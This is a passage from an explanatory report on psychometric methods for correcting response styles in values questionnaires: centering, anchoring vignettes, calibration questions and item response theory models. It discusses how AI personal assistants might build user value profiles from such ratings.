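Other studies provide some evidence on each side. Borg and Bardi cite a study of personality questionnaires by Rammstedt, Goldberg and Borg, in which the ratings of people with little formal education showed the expected five traits only after the researchers corrected for each person's mean. This would be expected if the mean largely reflected acquiescence, which is more common among people with less education. On the other hand, Schwartz reports that in Finland and Israel, people who present themselves in a socially desirable light are no more likely than others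 to rate values as important. That makes socially desirable responding a less likely explanation for a person's mean, but acquiescence could still explain it.

Borg and Bardi suggest analyzing raw ratings and conclude that routinely discarding each person's mean rating is premature. They leave open whether researchers should center ratings. That seems about right, since their results are hard to reconcile with the mean being pure noise but do not come close to showing that it mostly reflects real differences in values.

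### When centering makes scores more accurate

With simulated data, the researcher knows the true values and can check whether raw or centered scores are closer to them. In *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values*, Rudnev (2021) generated ratings from specific values and a common factor that affected every rating. When the common factor was present, centered scores were more accurate than raw scores, except when the values were consistently and positively correlated.

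Rudnev's 2020 preprint gives more detail on an earlier, small simulation. Centering tended to increase bias when the specific values correlated positively with each other or with the common factor. Raw scores were biased when the common factor varied much more than the specific values and when the specific values correlated negatively with each other.

The shift-and-stretch model gives a simple explanation for most of this. If the stretch is 1, there is no noise, and everything is measured from the population average, then a raw rating is wrong by the person's shift, *a*. Centering removes the shift, but it also removes the person's true average, *v̄*, so a centered score is wrong by *v̄*. Centering therefore helps if people differ more in their shifts than in their true averages, and hurts if they differ less.

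People's true averages differ more when the values are positively correlated. If ten values each have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated, high and low values mostly cancel within a person, and the true averages have a standard deviation of 0.32. If the values correlate at .3, some people are high on nearly everything, and the standard deviation of the true averages is 0.61. If the shift has a standard deviation of 0.5, centering reduces the typical error from 0.5 to 0.32 in the first case and increases it to 0.61 in the second.

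Researchers can't tell from real ratings which case applies, because a habit of answering high and values that truly rise and fall together both produce positive correlations. To choose the right correction, they would have to know what the common factor is. Rudnev lists several candidates, including response style, social desirability and overall level of motivation, but notes that they overlap and that nobody has shown any one of them to be the sole cause. Rudnev therefore recommends that researchers decide case by case whether to ipsatize, using an explicit theory of the common factor in their setting.

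All of this assumes that the goal is to recover each value's absolute importance. If values are by definition priorities, as Schwartz holds, then *v* − *v̄* is the quantity to recover, and losing *v̄* does no harm. Rudnev observes that the case for ipsatization depends on how one defines values. For an AI system, the definition matters less than how the system will use the scores.

### Does a personal assistant need more than relative values?

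An assistant doesn't need *v̄* to advise on a pure trade-off, where an option gains as much on one value as it loses on another. Suppose the assistant scores an option by multiplying its effect on each value by the user's weight for that value and adding up the products. Taking a job in another city adds 2 units of achievement and subtracts 2 units of caring for close others, so its score is 2 × the weight for achievement − 2 × the weight for caring. Adding a point to both weights doesn't change this score. One could argue that an assistant therefore never needs *v̄*, because users ask for advice when their values conflict.

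The two effects cancel only because they are equally large. If the job reduced caring by only 1 unit, every point added to both weights would raise the job's score by 1, and a high average rating would count in favor of moving. In general, the average rating is irrelevant only when each option's effects on all the values add up to the same total. The posts in the feed-ranking example had different totals, so a habit of setting every slider high changed their order.

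The average matters even more when a value competes with something that is not on the questionnaire. Suppose a first-aid course would add 1 unit of achievement and 1 of caring, but would take up a free weekend worth 8 points to the user. A user with weights of 6 and 5 should take the course, because 11 is more than 8, while a user with weights of 3 and 2 should stay home. Yet the two have identical centered profiles if the first user's other ratings are also 3 points higher. The average also matters when deciding how much extra to pay for a product that is better for the environment, or how much inconvenience to accept for a family custom.

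Pure trade-offs may also be a minority of requests for advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had a language model classify 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. It found 92 requests for personal advice, and 23 of these involved a conflict between central values from different regions of the circle. With so few requests, the true share could be from about 17 to 35 percent, and the count excludes conflicts that emerge only later in a conversation.

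In the remaining cases, an assistant may first have to decide whether to consider the user's values at all. Someone who asks which of two apartments to rent may want to hear about community and tradition, or only about rent and commuting time. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system decides this from the question alone, so it steers the reply in the same way whether the user rated every portrait "not like me" or "very much like me". If some people have low averages because values don't guide them much, as Borg and Bardi suspect, those people will get value-laden advice they have little use for.

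Keeping the average is also useful when an assistant updates its profile of a user over time. Moeller points out that subtracting each person's average makes everyone's mean zero, so the means can no longer show whether people differ. The same happens to one person's means at two times if the system centers each questionnaire separately. If a user's ratings all dropped from 5 to 3 over a year, the profile would stay the same. The drop might be a sign of depression, or just a change in how the user fills in questionnaires.

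Moeller's alternative is to rescale the ratings to the fixed range of the scale:

rescaled score = (rating − lowest category) ÷ (highest category − lowest category)

Rescaling ratings from a 1 to 6 scale to a 0 to 1 scale turns a 5 into .8 and a 2 into .2, regardless of the person's other answers. This keeps the information in the person's average rating, but it also keeps every shift and stretch in how they use the scale, so it doesn't correct for response style. Moeller also suggests adding items that contradict each other, which would help distinguish people who care about many things from people who agree with everything.

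A system could use centered scores to decide which values to favor and keep the person's average as a separate, less certain measure of how much weight to give values in general. When the average is unusually low or high, the system could also ask whether the user wants practical advice to take their values into account. Acquiescence can still bias the answer to a yes-or-no question, so it would be better to offer two sample replies, one with the values and one without, and let the user pick.

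## Anchoring vignettes and calibration questions

Centering corrects a person's ratings using only those ratings, so it can't separate a response habit from an opinion. An anchoring vignette adds information from outside the person's self-ratings. It is a short description of an invented person, whom every respondent rates on the same scale they use for themselves. Because everyone reads the same description, differences in the ratings should come from how people use the scale.

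In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), King, Murray and colleagues developed the method for political and health surveys. In one survey, they asked people how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". They then asked the same question about five invented people who lack clean drinking water. Alison, for example, supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and is likely to win. Moses can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence.

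### Placing a person relative to two vignettes

Suppose a survey asks how important tradition is to the respondent, from 1 to 6, and then asks the same about two invented people. Lena joins her family for one holiday a year and ignores its other customs. Omar keeps nearly all of his family's customs and plans his work around them. The respondent's own rating can be below Lena's (1), equal to Lena's (2), between the two (3), equal to Omar's (4) or above Omar's (5). With *J* vignettes there are 2*J* + 1 possible positions.

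| Respondent | Rating of Lena | Rating of Omar | Own rating | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Tomas | 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Amira | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Felix | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2, 3, 4 or 5 |
| Ruth | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Ines and Tomas both rate themselves 4, but Ines cares more about tradition than Omar does, and Tomas cares less. Each person's position depends only on the order of the three ratings. A response style can therefore shift, stretch or even bend the scale without changing that position, as long as the person applies it to the vignettes too and it doesn't push different opinions into the same category.

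Amira gives both vignettes the same rating, which leaves three possible positions. Felix rates them in the wrong order. His own rating equals Lena's, which suggests position 2, but it is above Omar's, which suggests position 5, so he could be anywhere from 2 to 5. Ruth also rates the vignettes equally, but her position is still clear because her own rating is above both. Researchers often handle unclear cases by giving every respondent the lowest position in their range, or every respondent the highest.

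The recoding also loses detail. Ines would be in position 5 whether she rated herself 4, 5 or 6. If ratings were exact numbers instead of categories, one could avoid this with a formula that King and colleagues use to explain the idea:

corrected score = (own rating − rating of Lena) ÷ (rating of Omar − rating of Lena)

In the shift-and-stretch model without noise, the subtractions remove the shift and the division removes the stretch. The result is 0 for someone like Lena and 1 for someone like Omar. Ines gets 1.5 and Tomas gets 0.33. Amira's score is undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

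King and colleagues tried the simpler method of asking people which vignette was closest to them. They found that it worked less well, partly because respondents had trouble remembering and comparing all the descriptions at once.

### Estimating the thresholds

The second version of the method is a statistical model of where one answer category ends and the next begins. King and colleagues illustrate these thresholds with age. If a survey offers only "child", "young adult", "middle-aged" and "elderly", a 45-year-old might choose "elderly" in a country where people die young and "middle-aged" in a richer one.

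In the model, a respondent perceives their own level with some random error and chooses category *k* if the perceived level lies between thresholds τ*ₖ*₋₁ and τ*ₖ*. The thresholds depend on the respondent's characteristics *V*, such as country, age, sex and education:

τ₁ = γ₁*V*

τ*ₖ* = τ*ₖ*₋₁ + exp(γ*ₖV*) for the higher thresholds

The exponential is always positive, which keeps the thresholds in order. It is hard to tell from self-ratings alone whether a group has high levels or low thresholds. The vignettes separate the two because the person described in each vignette has the same level for every respondent. The model treats ties and misorderings as partly random error. Only some of the respondents need to rate the vignettes.

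King and colleagues applied both versions to 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico. Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexican respondents, although Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election. The recoding reversed the order, and 40 percent of Chinese respondents rated themselves below Moses. In the model, the difference between the countries went from 0.67 in China's favor to 0.36 in Mexico's, on a scale where the random error has a standard deviation of 1. It took much less influence for Chinese respondents to answer "a little say" instead of none.

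Agreement with what the researchers expected is fairly weak evidence. A second application had a better check because some respondents also took an eye test. The average Chinese respondent saw at 6 meters what a person with normal vision sees at 10.8 meters, compared with 8.0 meters for the average Slovak. The self-ratings showed practically no difference between the countries before they were corrected with the vignettes, but clearly worse vision in China afterward.

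The model has a serious limitation for personal profiles because it predicts thresholds from measured characteristics. Two people of the same country, age, sex and education get the same thresholds even if one always chooses the end points. In the online sample of Benjamin and colleagues, demographics explained only 7 percent of the variance in shift and 14 percent in stretch, so a correction based on them would leave most of the variation in response style uncorrected. Some IRT models instead estimate thresholds for each person.

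### Testing the two assumptions

Both versions rely on response consistency, the assumption that a person uses the categories in the same way for themselves and for the people in the vignettes. Someone who is modest about themselves but generous to others violates it. Both also rely on vignette equivalence, the assumption that everyone perceives the same level in a description, apart from random error. King and colleagues found a violation while testing health questions. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would consider running 20 kilometers must be peculiar, if not mentally ill, so they would have judged that person less healthy than someone who could run only 5.

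One can test response consistency by having people unknowingly rate themselves. Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest (2011), in *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*, asked members of an internet panel to describe and rate their own health. In a later interview, the same people rated vignettes that were descriptions of their own health. If they used the scale the same way for themselves and for the vignettes, the two ratings should match. The ratings matched for sleep but not for mobility, concentration, breathing and mood, so for those either response consistency or one of the experiment's other assumptions failed. Kapteyn and colleagues suspect the other assumptions. For instance, a description may leave out something that affected the person's rating of their own health.

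Another approach compares the thresholds people use for vignettes with thresholds estimated from objective measures of their health. The results have been mostly unfavorable:

| Study | Respondents | Response consistency | Vignette equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2009), in *Slipping Anchor?* | Older people in England | Failed for mobility; failed one of two tests for cognition | Failed for both |
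| *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* | People aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries | Failed between countries | Failed between countries; held within some |

In the second study, vignette equivalence held within most of the African countries and failed within most of the Asian ones. These tests show that the assumptions are not exactly true, but not how large the resulting errors are. An imperfect correction can still be better than none, as it was in the eye test. The tests concern health, where an outside measure exists. Researchers have no such measure of how much a person values tradition, so they would find it much harder to tell whether a correction to a value profile had helped.

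### Vignettes in the PISA 2012 student survey

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds around the world. Its 2012 student survey included three vignettes about how much a teacher supports students and three about how well a teacher manages a class. In the vignette meant to show the least support, the teacher sets homework once a week and never returns it before examinations. Students used a four-category scale to say how far they agreed that this teacher was concerned about students' learning. They then rated their own teachers.

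He, Buchholz and Klieme (2017), in *Effects of anchoring vignettes on comparability and predictive validity of student self-reports*, analyzed the answers of 296,415 students in 64 countries and regions. Only 63 percent put the three support vignettes in the intended order without ties, and 72 percent did so for classroom management. About a quarter misordered the support vignettes, with shares ranging from 11 percent in Russia to 63 percent in Albania. Using only the highest and lowest vignettes raised the shares without ties or misorderings to 74 percent for support and 82 percent for classroom management, but left two fewer positions on the scale.

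Original and recoded scores for teacher support correlated at only about .5. Albania, Kazakhstan and Jordan had the highest original scores, while Shanghai, Macao and Singapore had the highest recoded ones. The recoded scores were also more comparable between countries in tests of measurement invariance. After recoding, the association between teacher support and mathematics achievement changed from slightly negative to positive.

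He and colleagues regard this as promising, and earlier PISA results looked even better. In the field trial, students who were more motivated in mathematics did better within countries, but countries with higher average motivation did worse. Recoding made both correlations positive. However, *A Note on Construct Validity of the Anchoring Method in PISA 2012* reports that this change may be due to only one of the three vignettes, and that the recoded scales have different underlying dimensions from the originals.

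The figures from He and colleagues may explain why one vignette had so much influence. In countries with better mathematics results, students judged the least supportive teacher more harshly (a correlation of .65), while judgments of the most supportive teacher were nearly unrelated to results (.08). Judging a vignette more harshly raises the recoded score of a student's own teacher, so the recoding favors high-achieving countries. This is appropriate if their students have higher standards. But students who misordered the support vignettes averaged 454 in mathematics, compared with 481 for the rest, so part of the correction may measure how well students read the descriptions.

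A more general objection is that recoding several answers with the same vignettes raises internal consistency and the correlations between the recoded variables, whether or not the recoding's assumptions hold. Von Davier, Shin and colleagues (2018) showed this with derivations and data in *The effects of vignette scoring on reliability and validity of self-reports*. It happens even if the original answers are independent random numbers.

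A simplified form of the correction, which subtracts the vignette rating from each answer, shows why. Suppose each person answers three questions and rates one vignette at random, with the same variance for all four responses. The three answers are uncorrelated, so their internal consistency is 0. After the subtraction, any two of the results correlate at .5 because they contain the same random number, and their internal consistency rises to .75, slightly higher than the average for Schwartz's 19 values.

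Higher internal consistency is therefore no evidence that vignettes improve a value profile. The shared component could also make invariance tests easier to pass, since it affects all the recoded items in the same way. After the recoding, He and colleagues found weaker associations with other rating scales, which fits a real reduction in response style. But shared vignettes could not have inflated those associations, because the two teacher scales had different vignettes and the other scales had none.

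### Vignettes for conscientiousness

Conscientiousness is closer to values than eyesight is, and countries' average self-ratings on it don't match objective criteria as expected. One suspected reason is that people in some countries judge themselves by stricter standards. Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012), in *Comparability of Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 21 Countries*, had participants rate themselves and 30 people described in vignettes. Average vignette ratings differed little between countries, and correcting for the differences barely changed the ranking of countries or how well it predicted the objective criteria. Different standards therefore don't seem to explain the mismatch.

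The companion study, *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries*, used ratings of 30 such vignettes to measure how often people chose extreme and neutral categories, and found clear differences between countries. The two findings are compatible, because people in different countries can give the invented people similar ratings on average but spread their ratings differently. For this trait, differences in spread may matter more than differences in the average, in which case subtracting a country's average vignette rating would correct the less important difference. Researchers can measure both with 30 vignettes, but few users of an AI system would rate 30 people for each trait.

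### Calibration questions

Benjamin and colleagues use a broader kind of anchor that they call calibration questions, which have the same right answer for everyone. Their main survey had 18, in groups of three. Nine were visual and asked about the darkness of circles, the curviness of lines and the size of regions on an invented continent. The other nine were vignettes about memory, access to information and freedom from crime.

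One way to correct for response styles is to treat the average answer to each calibration question as the common answer, then fit a straight line to each person's answers against those averages. The slope of the line is the person's stretch, and its height gives the shift. Suppose three circles get average ratings of 30, 50 and 70 for darkness, and one respondent rates them 45, 55 and 65. That person's line has a slope of 0.5, and a rating of 60 means the same on their scale as on the common one. If they rate their life satisfaction 75, which is 15 points above 60, dividing 15 by the slope gives 30, so the corrected rating is 90.

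In a check on the method, the correction strengthened the relationship between people's height in ordinary units and their rating of it from 0 to 100. It did the same for weight and several other measurable quantities.

But estimates for one person are noisy even with all 18 questions. The typical standard error of the stretch was 0.27. If the slope of 0.5 in the example had this error, slopes of 0.23 and 0.77 would both be plausible. The first would turn the rating of 75 into 125, which is off the scale, and the second would turn it into 79. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that correcting individual ratings is unlikely to be fruitful, and use calibration questions to correct averages, variances and correlations across a sample.

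This is a problem for a system that needs a profile of one user. One remedy would be to move uncertain estimates toward the average stretch of 1. The published figures imply that about half the variance in the estimated stretches is error, so a reasonable rule might halve each estimate's distance from 1. A stretch of 0.5 would then become 0.75, and the corrected rating would become 80. The error matters less if the system only needs the order of the values, which doesn't depend on the stretch.

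Visual questions, such as how dark a circle is, leave less room for interpretation than vignettes, but a person may rate darkness differently from well-being. People's average answers to the visual questions correlated at only .12 with their average well-being ratings, compared with .39 for the vignettes. The vignettes may better capture how people use the scale for questions about life, or respondents may fill in missing details from their own lives, so that happy people imagine happier characters. Asking about situations in other people's lives instead of the respondent's own gave nearly identical correlations, so changing the wording doesn't show which explanation is right.

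The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025) presents two expert reviews of the paper and is very favorable, but the reviewers note that calibration questions are costly to add. A revised version of the paper will include a large representative American sample, which should help show whether the results hold beyond online workers.

### Would vignettes work for values?

The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes invented people, but its portraits are not anchoring vignettes. Respondents rate how similar each person is to them, not how much that person cares about something, so two respondents with different values should give different answers. To add an anchor, a survey would have to introduce a second invented person, such as Omar, and ask how much the person in the portrait resembles him. That question is more confusing, and respondents might not answer it the way they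 answer questions about themselves.

A respondent's own values may also affect how they interpret and rate the description. Someone devoted to tradition might think that Omar, who keeps nearly all the customs, doesn't care much about them. If they judge their own behavior just as strictly, the correction rightly adjusts for this. If they judge only Omar strictly, or read something into the description that others don't, the correction creates an error. The ratings alone can't distinguish between these cases.

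Misreading the vignette can make users look either more alike or more different than they are. Suppose the stretch is 1, and respondents imagine Omar as closer to themselves than he is, by 30 percent of the distance. Subtracting the vignette rating then shrinks a true difference of 2 points between two respondents to 1.4. If they instead exaggerate their distance from Omar by 30 percent, the difference grows to 2.6.

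The number of questions is another obstacle. Three vignettes for each of 19 values would add 57 ratings and double the length of the questionnaire. Some researchers have proposed using one set of vignettes for several traits, but He and colleagues advise caution because people may not use the scale in the same way for every topic. *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes*, a study of refugees, found vignettes out of order in about 30 percent of its vignette data. Ratings of many of the vignettes were also unrelated to the self-ratings they were supposed to correct.

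A shared set of vignettes would do little for a system that follows a user's top two values. The formula for exact numbers applies the same subtraction and division to every value, so their order doesn't change. Using the five positions could even produce ties. If Ines rated caring 6, freedom 5 and tradition 4, all three would get the same position because they are above her 3 for Omar. Shared vignettes are more useful to systems that sort scores into fixed bands or compare users with each other.

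Separate vignettes for each value can correct for the reference-group effect, which centering can't do. If people judge Lena and Omar against the same national average they use for themselves, that average cancels out of the formula along with the shift. For a user from a country where nearly everyone values tradition, this could restore tradition to its proper place among the user's priorities. A system could ask fewer questions by requesting vignette ratings only when two values are in contention for a place among the targets, although asking the user to choose between the two would be quicker.

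Neither Poole and Jahanbakhsh nor Ghate and colleagues use vignettes or calibration questions, and the method does not appear to have been widely adopted elsewhere in AI personalization, though small projects are easy to miss. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) uses anchor statements for a different purpose, to convert survey answers written by language models into ratings without relying on the model to rate itself. In tests on English-language consumer topics, anchors for satisfaction and purchase intent gave exactly the right rating 88 to 90 percent of the time. Anchors for ease and importance did so only 33 to 56 percent of the time, which is discouraging for values, since a value profile consists entirely of judgments of importance.

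## Modeling response style with item response theory

Vignettes and calibration questions make a questionnaire longer. Item response theory (IRT) needs no extra questions, because it estimates a respondent's style from the answers they have already given and a large sample of other people's answers. If an IRT model includes extreme response style as an unobserved trait, it can estimate at the same time how much someone cares about tradition and how much they favor the end points of the scale.

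### Adding a style to an ordinary model

In the generalized partial credit model, a common IRT model for ordered categories, each person has a single trait θ, such as how much they care about tradition. Its unit is the standard deviation in the population, and 0 is the average. Each category *k* gets a weight:

weight of *k* = exp(α × *sₖ* × θ + *cₖ*)

On a five-category scale, the scores *sₖ* are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so a higher θ favors higher categories. The slope α measures how strongly the answers depend on the trait, and *cₖ* measures how attractive category *k* is to everyone. The probability of a category is its weight divided by the sum of all five weights.

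The multidimensional nominal response model adds a second trait, η, for extreme response style:

weight of *k* = exp(α × *sₖ* × θ + β × *eₖ* × η + *cₖ*)

Here *eₖ* is 1 for the two end points and 0 for the other categories, so a high η makes both end points more likely. To include a midpoint response style, researchers add a third trait that makes only the middle category more likely.

Suppose both slopes are 1, the five values of *cₖ* are −2, −1, 0, −1 and −2, and the respondent cares slightly more about tradition than average (θ = 0.5). These are the probabilities of each answer if the person has a low, average or high extreme style:

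| Category | Weight at average style | Low style (η = −1.5) | Average style (η = 0) | High style (η = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 11.6% | 9.9% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 2.72 | 52.0% | 44.5% | 27.0% |
| 4 | 1.65 | 31.5% | 27.0% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 4.3% | 16.4% | 44.5% |

The weight of category 5, for example, is exp(4 × 0.5 − 2) = 1, and a style of 1.5 multiplies it by exp(1.5) = 4.48. The same opinion gives an average rating of 3.27, 3.45 or 3.87, depending on the style. The average rises because this person already leans toward agreement, so most of the extra end-point answers are 5s. For someone with θ = 0, 1s and 5s would increase equally and the average would stay at 3.

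### An answer as three decisions

An item response tree (IRTree) model breaks an answer down into yes-or-no decisions. With five categories, the first is whether to choose the middle, the second is which side to take, and the third is whether to go all the way to the end. In the simplest version, the first decision depends on the person's midpoint style, the second on their opinion and the third on their extreme style. Each has the probability

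exp(*x*) ÷ (1 + exp(*x*))

where *x* is the person's trait minus the difficulty of that decision for the item.

If *x* is −0.2, 1.25 and −0.7 for the three decisions, the probabilities are .45 for choosing the middle, .78 for agreeing and .33 for going to the end. To answer 5, the person has to avoid the middle, agree and go to the end, which has a probability of .55 × .78 × .33 = .14. If their extreme style is 1.5 higher, the probability of going to the end rises to .69 and the probability of a 5 rises to .30. The probability of a 4 falls from .29 to .13, so the total probability of agreeing stays at .43.

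*What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?* (2019) points out that such a model is not ordinal in the trait as a whole. A stronger opinion makes agreement more likely but doesn't make a 5 more likely relative to a 4. This is a serious drawback for a value profile. Mara, the invented respondent from the first example, rated four values 6, 5, 4 and 3, which all report some likeness to the person described. If her opinion decides only which side of the scale she answers on, the tree would treat all four ratings as the same answer. Newer versions avoid this by letting the opinion influence the last decision too.

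### Two meanings of extreme style

In the nominal model, an extreme style changes how often a person agrees. In the example, the probability of a 4 or 5 rises from 36 percent when the style is low to 61 percent when it is high, but a 5 is 7.4 times as likely as a 1 at every level of the style. In a tree model, the style doesn't affect how often a person agrees, but it changes the ratio of 5s to 1s if the opinion also influences the last decision.

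In the nominal model, a person with an extreme response style is drawn to both ends of the scale from the start, while in the tree model they first decide whether they agree and then exaggerate how strongly. Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for Extreme Response Style*, find the tree model closer to the usual idea of extreme response style, which is that it should affect how strongly people agree but not whether they agree.

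The tree model is less convincing for middle answers. It treats them as a refusal to take a side, so under the model they provide no information about the person's opinion. *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles as Opposite Poles* prefers the nominal model partly for this reason. The right treatment depends on why people choose the middle. *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (2020) notes that a middle answer can express a moderate view or serve as a "dumping ground" for people who are unsure. The Portrait Values Questionnaire avoids this problem because it has no middle category.

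### Fitting the wrong model

To find out how much the choice of model matters, Schoenmakers and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average trait and the same spread. The second group's average extreme style equaled the first group's or was one standard deviation higher or lower. Everyone answered 10 or 20 four-category items, and in some conditions the items were hard to agree with. They generated answers from each model, then analyzed them with both models and with the partial credit model, which ignores style. They repeated each condition 500 times.

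The table shows the average estimated difference between the two groups, in standard deviations, on ten items that were hard to agree with. The second group had the more extreme response style. The true difference between the groups is zero.

| Model that generated the answers | Nominal model fitted | Tree fitted | Style ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 0.00 | −0.19 | −0.51 |
| Tree | +0.18 | 0.00 | −0.34 |

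When the analysis ignores style, the second group seems to have less of the trait, because most people disagree with such items and an extreme style turns their disagreement into 1s. On a values questionnaire, the error would go the other way, because ratings of popular values are close to the top. Either correction was better than none, but the tree corrects too little when the nominal model is true, and the nominal model overcorrects enough to reverse the apparent difference when the tree is true.

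When the items were neither easy nor hard to agree with, the estimated group averages were accurate but the estimated spread was not. The second group's true variance was 1. For answers generated by the nominal model, the analysis that ignored style estimated this variance as 2.41, and the tree model estimated it as 1.36. For answers generated by the tree model, the nominal model estimated it as 0.73. Such errors would matter for a system that gives special treatment to users whose scores are far from the average.

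When the two groups had the same average style, all three analyses recovered the group averages and variances. But Schoenmakers and colleagues found that the wrong model still biased individual scores, which make up a personal profile.

The models can also give different results on real data. On nine items about work ethic in mathematics, Malaysian students scored 0.36 standard deviations below Costa Rican students in the model without response style. The gap was 0.15 in the tree model and 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, in the nominal model. The researchers picked these countries because the models' results differed for them, so the example doesn't show how common such differences are. The tree model fitted slightly better than the nominal model, and both fitted far better than the model without response style.

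### Do the style estimates measure style?

Zhang and Wang also used the German student data discussed earlier to check whether the styles estimated by IRT models matched how students answered the 60 unrelated questions. They compared the nominal model, a tree and a third model that sorts people into groups with different styles. The extreme style estimated from nine confidence items correlated with the share of extreme answers on the unrelated questions at .65 in the nominal model and .64 in the tree. For the midpoint style, the correlations were .58 in the nominal model and .39 in the tree. The grouping model was poor at detecting the midpoint style.

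A second dataset, from 1,725 students in Shanghai, was harder for the models. The students took a mathematics test and rated their confidence on eight mathematics tasks on a four-point scale. Correcting for response style improved the confidence scores: their correlation with test results rose from .59 to .64 in the nominal model and .67 in the tree model, while their correlation with extreme answers on 30 unrelated questions fell from .30 to .01 and .11, respectively.

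The estimates of style were much worse. The share of extreme answers on the unrelated questions had almost no correlation with test results (.04), so a good estimate of style should also be almost uncorrelated with them.

| Model and items used | Correlation of estimated style with extreme answers elsewhere | Correlation of estimated style with test results |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal model, confidence only | .41 | .28 |
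| Nominal model, confidence and anxiety | .51 | .07 |
| Tree, confidence only | .37 | .51 |
| Tree, confidence and anxiety | .47 | .40 |

With only the confidence items, the tree model's estimate of response style was more closely related to mathematical ability than to response style. A student who strongly agrees with all eight statements may be very confident or may favor the end points of the scale, and those answers don't distinguish the two. Adding five items about mathematics anxiety helped because a confident student has no reason to agree strongly with those too.

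Merhof, Böhm and Meiser (2023), in *Separation of Traits and Extreme Response Style in IRTree Models*, reproduced the problem with simulated respondents who had no response style. They fitted a tree in which opinion affected only which side of the scale a respondent chose. When the average respondent was neutral about the items, the estimated style did not correlate with the trait. When the average respondent was one standard deviation above neutral, the correlation was .74. A researcher using this model would wrongly conclude that people with strong opinions prefer the end points. Using 40 items instead of 5, or 2,000 people instead of 100, made little difference.

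Letting the opinion influence the last decision solved this. The estimated style then hardly varied between people, as it should when nobody has a response style. In real answers from 4,411 PISA participants, the same change reduced the correlation between extreme response style and students' opinion of their own reading from .41 to .19. Ratings of popular values are also mostly on one side of the scale, so a developer who fits a tree to value ratings should use the newer version.

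Weijters, as described earlier, advised against measuring opinions and styles from the same answers. Falk and Ju (2020), in *Estimation of Response Styles Using the Multidimensional Nominal Response Model*, provide some evidence that a model can separate the two better than a simple count can. They used 586 people's answers to 35 items about quality of life, on a seven-point scale. When they counted end-point answers, people with either a very high or a very low quality of life appeared to have an extreme style. The nominal model's estimates showed no such pattern. But such models usually assume that trait and style follow a joint normal distribution, which rules out a U-shaped relationship, so the missing pattern is only weak evidence that the model separated them correctly.

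### Acquiescence factors

Researchers usually handle acquiescence with factor analysis, a related method that explains the answers to many items by a few underlying factors. They use opposite statements and add a factor that raises agreement with all of them. If 0 is the middle of the scale, the simplest version is

answer to a statement = opinion + acquiescence

answer to its opposite = −opinion + acquiescence

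Half the difference between the two answers gives the opinion, and half the sum gives the acquiescence. Someone who answers +2 and +1 has an opinion of 0.5 and an acquiescence of 1.5.

The Portrait Values Questionnaire has no opposite items, so factor analysis of its answers can't separate acquiescence from a general attachment to values any better than centering can. The nominal model has a similar difficulty. Falk and Ju warn that on a four-point scale, an acquiescence trait that favors the top two categories may be too similar to an ordinary trait. The category scores for the two traits, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 2, 3, correlate at .89, so the model has little information to separate the traits.

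### Scores for a single user

One person's answers are not enough to estimate any model's item parameters. A nominal model of all 57 portraits, with 19 values and an extreme response style, would have 399 item parameters and 190 correlations between traits. The developer has to estimate these from a large sample, and the software then uses them to score each new user's 57 answers.

Merhof and colleagues also simulated people whose answers depended on opinion and extreme style. The correlation between estimated and true opinions was about .82 with the tree model that generated the answers and .81 with a model that ignored style. With only 100 people and five items, the more complex tree model did slightly worse than the simpler models. These correlations measure how well a model ranks people on one trait, so they could hide a larger improvement for the few people with very strong styles. Still,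 they suggest that most users would gain little from modeling style, because noise in a short scale causes more error than style does.

*Competing for the same value segments*, the study of Dutch voters mentioned earlier, used a related statistical model to separate response style from values. But the study used the model to divide voters into segments, where errors about individuals matter less than in a personal profile.

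#### Scores that move toward the average

When a person gives few answers, their IRT score stays close to the population average. The usual scoring method, which Falk and Ju explain, averages over every possible combination of traits, weighting each by how well it fits the answers and how common it is in the population.

In their worked example with three items, people who choose no end points get a style score of −0.34, and people who choose one, two or three get 0.08, 0.83 and 1.74. Someone who avoids the end points every time scores only a third of a standard deviation below average because three answers are weak evidence. These figures are rough, since the example allows for only three levels of style. On the Portrait Values Questionnaire, all 57 answers provide evidence about a user's style, but only three items measure each value.

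This can change the order of a user's values. If the software scores each value separately, the final score is roughly the score from the answers alone times the reliability of that value's items. Suppose a user's answers put humility 1.5 standard deviations above average and tradition 1.1 above. If the reliabilities are .48 for humility and .72 for tradition, the lowest and the average internal consistency that Schwartz reports, the final scores are 0.72 and 0.79, so tradition moves ahead because its items are more consistent.

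Moving scores toward the average makes them more accurate across many users, but it most distorts the scores of users with unusual values, who may have the most to gain from personalization. Developers face the same tradeoff when they calibrate people's ratings of AI responses.

#### The zero point

Answers alone don't determine the zero point of a trait's scale, so researchers usually set the average of each trait across respondents to 0. A system that picks a user's two highest IRT scores would therefore favor the values on which the user is unusually high compared with other respondents, as it would with national norms.

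The software can avoid this by converting each score back into a rating. It calculates the average rating the model predicts for someone with the user's trait and an average style. In the example with five categories, the three styles gave average ratings of 3.27, 3.45 and 3.87 for the same opinion, and the conversion would give 3.45 for all three if the trait estimate were exact. This puts the user's values back on a common scale and removes the effect of the extreme style.

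#### When style and values look alike

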